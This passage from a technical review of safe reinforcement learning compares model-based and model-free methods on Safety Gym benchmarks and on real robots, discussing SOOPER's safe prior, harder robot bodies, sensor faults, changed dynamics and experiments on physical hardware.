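Suppose the limit on discounted cost is 2.5, the agent has already incurred 1.0, and the estimated future cost is 1.2 after discounting. The total is 2.2, so the agent takes the action. If the networks disagreed more about the action's effects, the estimate might be 1.8. The total would then be 2.8, and the prior would take over.

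The agent improves its policy on imagined episodes, which end wherever the prior policy would take over. The final reward is a cautious estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there. The agent is therefore rewarded for avoiding a takeover only where the new policy can safely do better.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the limit in every training episode. The proof assumes that the prior is safe and that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. In their PointGoal1 experiment, they trained the prior on 2 million recorded steps. SOOPER stayed within the limit during further learning and outperformed the other methods.

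All the methods in that experiment started with the same prior, and Wendl and colleagues write that they used their model-based architecture in all experiments. The results therefore mainly compare ways of using a prior. The training count also excludes any violations in the 2 million recorded steps.

Giving both model-based and model-free methods a safe prior would probably narrow the gap in violations, because it would remove much of the dangerous early period when a Lagrangian penalty is still low. It might narrow the gap in sample efficiency less, since the agent would still have to learn to improve on the prior.

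### Harder bodies

Most of the evidence for model-based methods comes from Point and Car, which are easy to predict. Ray and colleagues designed even Doggo so that random actions should keep it upright and move it around. A robot that falls over after a few random steps would give a model much less useful data, and each fall might damage the robot.

Legs and wheels that slip or hit things are harder to model because a small change in position can decide whether contact happens. Model-free methods don't have to predict these contacts, but they still have to learn to control the body. Constrained model-free methods struggle with this on Safety-Gymnasium's harder tasks. The table gives the highest return that any of Ji and colleagues' eight constrained methods achieved within the cost limit, as a share of unconstrained PPO's return.

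| Robot | Goal, level 1 | Circle, level 1 | Button, level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 72% | 86% | 0% |
| Racecar | 119% | 79% | No method met the limit |
| Ant | 29% | 60% | 10% |

The four-legged Ant lost much more return than the other robots on Goal. Racecar, whose steering resembles a real car's, did well on Goal but failed on Button, as Point did. Button has moving gremlins and wrong buttons to avoid, so a complicated body is only one source of difficulty. Timing also matters, and predicting where a gremlin is going with a model should help.

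In Latyshev and colleagues' results with Ant and Doggo, SPOWL's advantage in return was very large, but its advantage in training violations over a strict PPO-Lagrangian agent disappeared. Harder bodies may therefore strengthen the case for model-based methods as a way to learn the task but weaken it as a way to avoid accidents.

### Sensor faults and changed conditions

Safety Gym's pseudo-lidar never fails, and its readings are never delayed. Wang and colleagues describe what might happen with less reliable sensing. A robot approaches a hidden obstacle, and its internal state no longer includes the obstacle's correct position. The model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and a delay in carrying out the action leaves too little time to stop.

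A model-free policy that reacts only to the current reading would miss a hidden obstacle. A latent world model has a memory, which might retain an obstacle that has just passed out of view but could also retain a false reading after the sensor has recovered. Which effect is larger probably depends on the fault. A simple experiment could test this by blanking or delaying some lidar bins for both families and counting the extra unsafe steps.

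Safety Gym also does not test how agents cope with changes in physical conditions. Every new layout comes from the same random process, and the physics stays the same, so data from any episode help a learned model predict all the others. If a real robot's tyre wears down or the floor gets wet, the old data become misleading, and a planner may choose a manoeuvre that no longer works.

Removing the planner doesn't fully solve this. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy trained on imagined experience can still carry the model's biases, even if it never uses the model after training. A model-free policy avoids that source of error, but it has also adapted to the old conditions and may need many new steps to adjust. A model-based agent could adapt faster if it detected the change and gave recent data more weight.

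SOOPER provides the best evidence against the worry about changed physics. Wendl and colleagues trained its priors under altered dynamics and then continued training under the true dynamics on five tasks, including Safety Gym environments. SOOPER stayed within the safety limit throughout training on all five. But it had a safe policy to fall back on, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary planner would do as well.

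Ray and colleagues also propose testing the reverse of their first transfer problem, where the safety requirements stay the same but the task changes. An agent might forget how to avoid hazards while it learns to push a box. A separate dynamics and cost model could help, because most of what the model has learned about the robot and the hazards would still apply.

### Results on real robots

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that results from Safety-Gymnasium may not carry over to complex, safety-critical applications, and they name tests on physical robots as future work. Several studies have measured safety while training robots outside these benchmarks, but they don't directly compare model-based and model-free methods.

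Wendl and colleagues trained SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car, with 60 control decisions per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, despite delays in its motors and in the system that tracked its position. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. Over five seeds, the final policy earned roughly twice as much reward as the prior, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. Individual runs could still have exceeded the limit, and they report no results for a model-free method on the car.

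*Recovery RL* compared its method with others on a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to avoid obstacles using overhead camera images. The method traded off violations and task successes three times as efficiently as the next best method on the robot, compared with 2 to 20 times in simulation. The comparison tested the value of a separate recovery policy and earlier examples of violations, not that of a learned dynamics model.

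*Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots* (2020) studies tasks in which a robot arm must press against objects. It adds a fail-safe mechanism that lets a real arm explore random actions without supervision, and it counts collisions during training. Penalising safety violations made training safer and faster. One agent reached a reward of 100 by 12,000 steps with the penalty, but took up to 20,000 without it. In SAVED's navigation task, by contrast, a large penalty slowed learning. The experiment on the robot arm compares reward functions and control schemes, so it offers little evidence about model-based learning.

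These studies show that robots can improve through real experience while keeping violations low, but they do not establish whether the two families rank the same way on hardware as in simulation. The model-based advantage in training time probably matters more on hardware. At the Point robot's rate of 50 steps per second, 10,000 steps take 200 seconds and 10 million take about 56 hours. An agent that stayed exactly at the usual cost limit would spend 83 minutes of those 56 hours in unsafe states.

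The race car would be a good platform for the missing test. A SAC-Lagrangian agent and a model-based agent could start with the same prior and drive the same course for the same number of steps. The experimenters could then count how often each agent hit a tyre before it beat the prior by a preset margin.
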